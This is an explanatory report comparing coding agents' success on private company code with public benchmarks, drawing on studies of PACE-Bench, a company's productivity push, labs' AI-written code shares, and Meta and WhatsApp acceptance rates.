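Opus 4.8 resolved 87% of the tasks at Databricks and 15 of 23 coding tasks (65%) at Fullscript without added skills. It fully delivered 7% of the tasks on PACE-Bench, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba built from enterprise software projects. This 80-point spread across private codebases is far larger than any like-for-like gap between public and private code in SWE-bench Pro.

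PACE-Bench tasks are much larger. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 43 tasks whose reference solutions change a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files. The agent gets a product requirements document with the business rules and edge cases for a whole feature. Experts checked the 750 acceptance criteria, about 17 per task. A language model reads the relevant code to judge how well the change meets each criterion, and its verdicts agreed with expert consensus 95.2% of the time. A change counts as delivered if it earns at least 95 of 100 points and misses no criterion entirely.

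GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 78.1 but only six complete deliveries (14.0%). Across the eight main models, 72% of the lost credit came from unfinished features and from components that the agent wrote but never connected to the rest of the system. Unconnected components are to be expected in a large codebase, where a new component may do nothing until someone registers it in a distant file.

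The average score had almost no correlation with the size of the task, whether measured by lines changed, files changed, number of criteria or length of the document. The share of criteria that were implicit, meaning the agent had to infer them, mattered more. The eight models averaged 75.0 points on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were implicit, and 56.8 where more than half were. Deng and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped steeply as the number of files increased, but there a single missed file can fail the whole task, whereas this analysis uses partial scores. PACE-Bench's tasks are also nearly all large, which makes any effect of size harder to detect.

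These results fit those from SnowPR and Databricks, where the descriptions leave less to infer and the scores are high. The results don't prove that the descriptions cause the difference in scores, because the benchmarks also differ in size of change and grading method.

The companies have a good practical reason to build such tests, since an average over public projects may be a poor guide to one particular codebase. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposed changes take to resolve on public projects, and that repositories differ more for agents than for human developers. The companies' main assumption is that a score on a company's own past changes predicts an agent's later work there better than a public benchmark does. The paper does not test this assumption,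 and nobody has yet shown that it is true.

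## What companies report from daily use

Companies also publish figures from everyday work, in which coding agents do new tasks for developers instead of redoing past changes that are checked by hidden tests. These figures suggest agents are useful on private code. At one software company, developers opened twice as many pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) in April 2026 as in early 2025. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merges to its model Claude.

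In daily work, people decide which tasks an agent gets, explain what they want and fix what it gets wrong, so these reports don't show how well agents handle unseen code on their own. The reports also can't show how much worse agents do on private code, because the companies publish no matching figures for public code.

### What the measures count

Measures from daily use are less strict than a resolve rate, which covers every task in a fixed set, with the agent working unaided.

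| Measure | What it counts | Main difference from a resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines attributed to AI, out of all new or merged lines | Leaves out failed attempts |
| Merged changes per developer | Pull requests merged in a month | Also rises if people work longer or split their work into smaller changes |
| Acceptance rate | Changes merged, out of those the agent proposed | Leaves out tasks that never led to a proposal, and depends on the reviewers |
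| Revert rate | Changes that undo earlier ones, out of all changes | Misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in another way |
| Intervention rate | Tasks in which a person stepped in | Depends on how closely people watch the agent |

A company can have a high share of AI-written code even if its agents often fail. Suppose an agent has a resolve rate of 50% per attempt, and developers let it try each task up to three times before they write the code themselves. If the attempts are independent and the tasks are the same size, the agent will write 87.5% of the code (1 − 0.5³).

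Acceptance rates used to measure how often engineers kept the code a tool suggested as they typed. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that engineers at Meta kept 22% of the suggestions that CodeCompose displayed. More recent rates mostly concern whole changes, which are harder to get right but often go through tests before anyone sees them.

### A company that set out to double its output

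*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit how much its developers used them. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

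The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI tools may not have caused all of this increase, because the company's target and other changes could also have raised output. To estimate the tools' effect, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, and used coworkers' output to estimate how it would have changed without the tool.

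Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after adopting a tool, while colleagues without one go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the tool's estimated effect under this design is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. Developers at this company adopted the tools in different months, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did, which helps separate the tools' effect from changes that affected everyone at once.

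The size of the gain depends on how much the analysis adjusts for:

| Comparison | Monthly pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Average active developer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Same developer, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, adjusted for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adoption, with the same adjustment | 1.22 |
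| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. It includes a gain that grows as a developer accumulates AI-written code, but part of that gain may appear only because productive developers accumulate such code faster. The estimates in the last two rows avoid this problem, but they average people who had just started with people who had months of practice. He and colleagues argue that the lowest estimates understate a gain that grows with use. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

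Whichever estimate is right, the effect is probably smaller at other companies. He and colleagues call their results an upper bound because this company was young and keen on AI, had many new repositories and set a public target. It also spent heavily on Claude Code, whose average cost rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer more than doubled. But counts of lines and pull requests don't measure the value of the added code.

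### Merges and reverts under lighter review

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Because the number of pull requests also doubled, the number left unmerged rose from about two per developer per month to between six and seven, though some of the latest may have been waiting for review.

A merge also became weaker evidence that the code was good, because people reviewed less of it. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

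Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. That is mildly reassuring, but the measure doesn't show whether the reverted code came from AI. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and acknowledge that the measures miss defects and maintenance problems.

In the study, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. All of this is company code, so whether a repository was public can't explain the difference. Newer repositories used more modern technology, which models may know better from public code, and older ones may depend more on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the code's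 age from that of its technology.

AI doesn't always help on public code either. He and colleagues cite an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. The trial used early-2025 tools and measured time instead of pull requests, so the two results are hard to compare, but both fit the idea that agents help less in old, complicated codebases.

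### The laboratories' own code

AI companies report especially high shares of AI-written code. These figures are self-reported, and the companies sell the tools they describe.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026 can be attributed to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include other automatically generated code. Its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. In January, a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%.

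The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. He didn't explain whether Google counts lines or whole changes, or whether it includes accepted autocomplete suggestions, so the small difference between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% is meaningless. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024, so the share has clearly risen, even though Google's definition of it is unclear.

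An outside count is much lower than the companies' figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds traces of AI-written code in 17% of recent pull requests. This count and the companies' figures can both be right, because it measures pull requests instead of lines and misses any AI use that leaves no trace.

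OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's research staff and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

That figure covers only successes, so agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. For example, if they succeeded at 80% of the tasks, they completed fewer than 40% without an intervention. But some interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents might have done better alone than this suggests.

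Anthropic's closest comparable figure looks more favourable. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of its staff's Claude Code sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and staff had chosen the tasks. OpenAI sorted tasks by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they were, so the two results don't show which company's agents need less help.

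### Deployments that count rejected changes

Some companies publish how many changes their tools proposed as well as how many they merged. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an agent at Meta that starts from a failing test and tries to fix the code. These are its results from February to April 2025:

| Stage | Changes | Share of those proposed |
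|---|---|---|
| Proposed to engineers | 1,589 | 100% |
| Reviewed | 1,285 | 81% |
| Merged | 405 | 25.5% |

The agent could propose a change only after the failing test passed, a judge model approved the change, and Meta's wider automated tests succeeded. A benchmark based on those tests would have counted nearly all 1,589 changes as successes, but engineers merged only a quarter of them.

The agent solved 42.3% of the 123 past failures in Meta's offline benchmark. That figure counts attempts that never produced a working change, while the 25.5% acceptance rate leaves them out, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the agent did worse in real work than in testing.

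Rejection didn't always mean that a fix was bad. Maddila and colleagues read 100 of the engineers' comments, and 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed unpredictably. Another 19 described partly correct fixes as useful, often as a starting point for the engineer's own solution, and the acceptance rate doesn't count that benefit. But engineers also sometimes merged imperfect fixes because they still improved the code.

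At WhatsApp, acceptance varied widely with the kind of task. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 accepted changes over 25 months. In 2024 the system fixed eleven kinds of code warning, six of which are shown in the table. It followed a fixed sequence of steps, so it was not a coding agent in the full sense.

| Kind of change | Merged | Share of those proposed |
|---|---|---|
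| Performance warnings in Swift code | 15 | 100% |
| Memory leaks and similar faults in Objective-C | 90 | 87% |
| Uses of an unsafe Erlang library | 252 | 83% |
| Conversions with an internal Erlang library | 105 | 41% |
| Android calls moved to an internal wrapper | 708 | 31% |
| Warnings in C, C++ and Objective-C | 65 | 18% |

These figures work out to an acceptance rate of about 36% across all eleven kinds of warning. Without the Android wrapper task, the same system's rate would have been about 45%. Mao and colleagues chose the warnings partly by what language models could handle at the time, so the 36% doesn't describe WhatsApp's code as a whole.

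The two tasks in the table that involve internal libraries had fairly low rates, which would fit the difficulty models have with private libraries. But the C-family warnings, which were mostly about inconsistent annotations, also had fairly low rates, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

Mao and colleagues report that developers accepted 60% of changes without edits and took over and revised the other 40%. In the system's first project, which matched privacy requirements to automated checks, only 108 of the 290 merged changes (37%) had no human edits.

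### What a merge can hide

Pull requests in public repositories, which researchers can inspect individually, show that a merge may involve little checking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 attempts by agents to make public software faster, of which developers merged 57%. The person who had run the agent did the merging for 84% of the merged Claude Code changes and 95% of the merged Cursor changes. Of 306 such self-merged changes, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from a person.

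Human help can be just as hard to see. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged changes by agents and found human involvement in 15.4%. Humans were involved in 29 of 49 changes by GitHub's Copilot and 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Codex may have needed less help, but its users may also have corrected its work before opening the pull request, where the researchers couldn't see it. A company that counts interventions only during review would also miss any earlier corrections.

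### Why useful agents may still do much worse on private code

Coding agents can be widely used on private code even if they succeed much less often there than on public code, because an agent doesn't need a high success rate to save time. Suppose a developer needs two hours to write a change, or 15 minutes to give the task to an agent and check the result. If the developer throws away every failed attempt and writes the change by hand, the agent saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in eight. If its success rate fell from 80% on public code to 40% on private code, the average saving would fall from 81 minutes per change to 33.

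Developers also learn which tasks to hand over. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that on public projects, developers merge structured, easily checked changes more often than new functions or restructured code. An invented example shows how the choice of tasks can hide a gap:

| Code | Easy tasks resolved | Hard tasks resolved | Success with an even mix | Success with nine easy tasks in ten |
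|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 95% | 55% | 75% | 91% |
| Private | 90% | 30% | 60% | 84% |

With an even mix of easy and hard tasks, the agent's success rate is 15 points lower on private code than on public code. If developers choose mostly easy tasks on both, the gap shrinks to seven points. If they choose mostly easy tasks only on private code, the agent's success rate there (84%) is higher than on an even mix of public tasks (75%), even though it is worse at both easy and hard tasks on private code.

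Help from people has a similar effect. In SWE-CoWork, agents passed more of the tests when they had the complete requirements from the start. A developer who knows the codebase can supply the same kind of information in a few sentences, or notice after ten minutes that the agent is editing the wrong module. The result then reflects the developer's knowledge of the private code as well as the agent's ability.

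AI laboratories can train models on their own repositories, so their coding agents may be working on code that was in the training data. Meta's repair agent used a model that the company had fine-tuned internally. Developers can also tune a coding tool to their own codebase, as Snowflake does with SnowPR. According to Fortune, Claude Code writes about 90% of its own code, but few codebases could suit it better.

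A company could measure the gap in daily use by studying developers who maintain both open-source and private projects. It would have to record each task before anyone decided whether to give it to an agent, assign some tasks to agents at random, and count abandoned attempts and human repairs as well as merges. Even then, the two kinds of project might differ in age, size and documentation, and results from He and colleagues suggest that age alone could matter a great deal.
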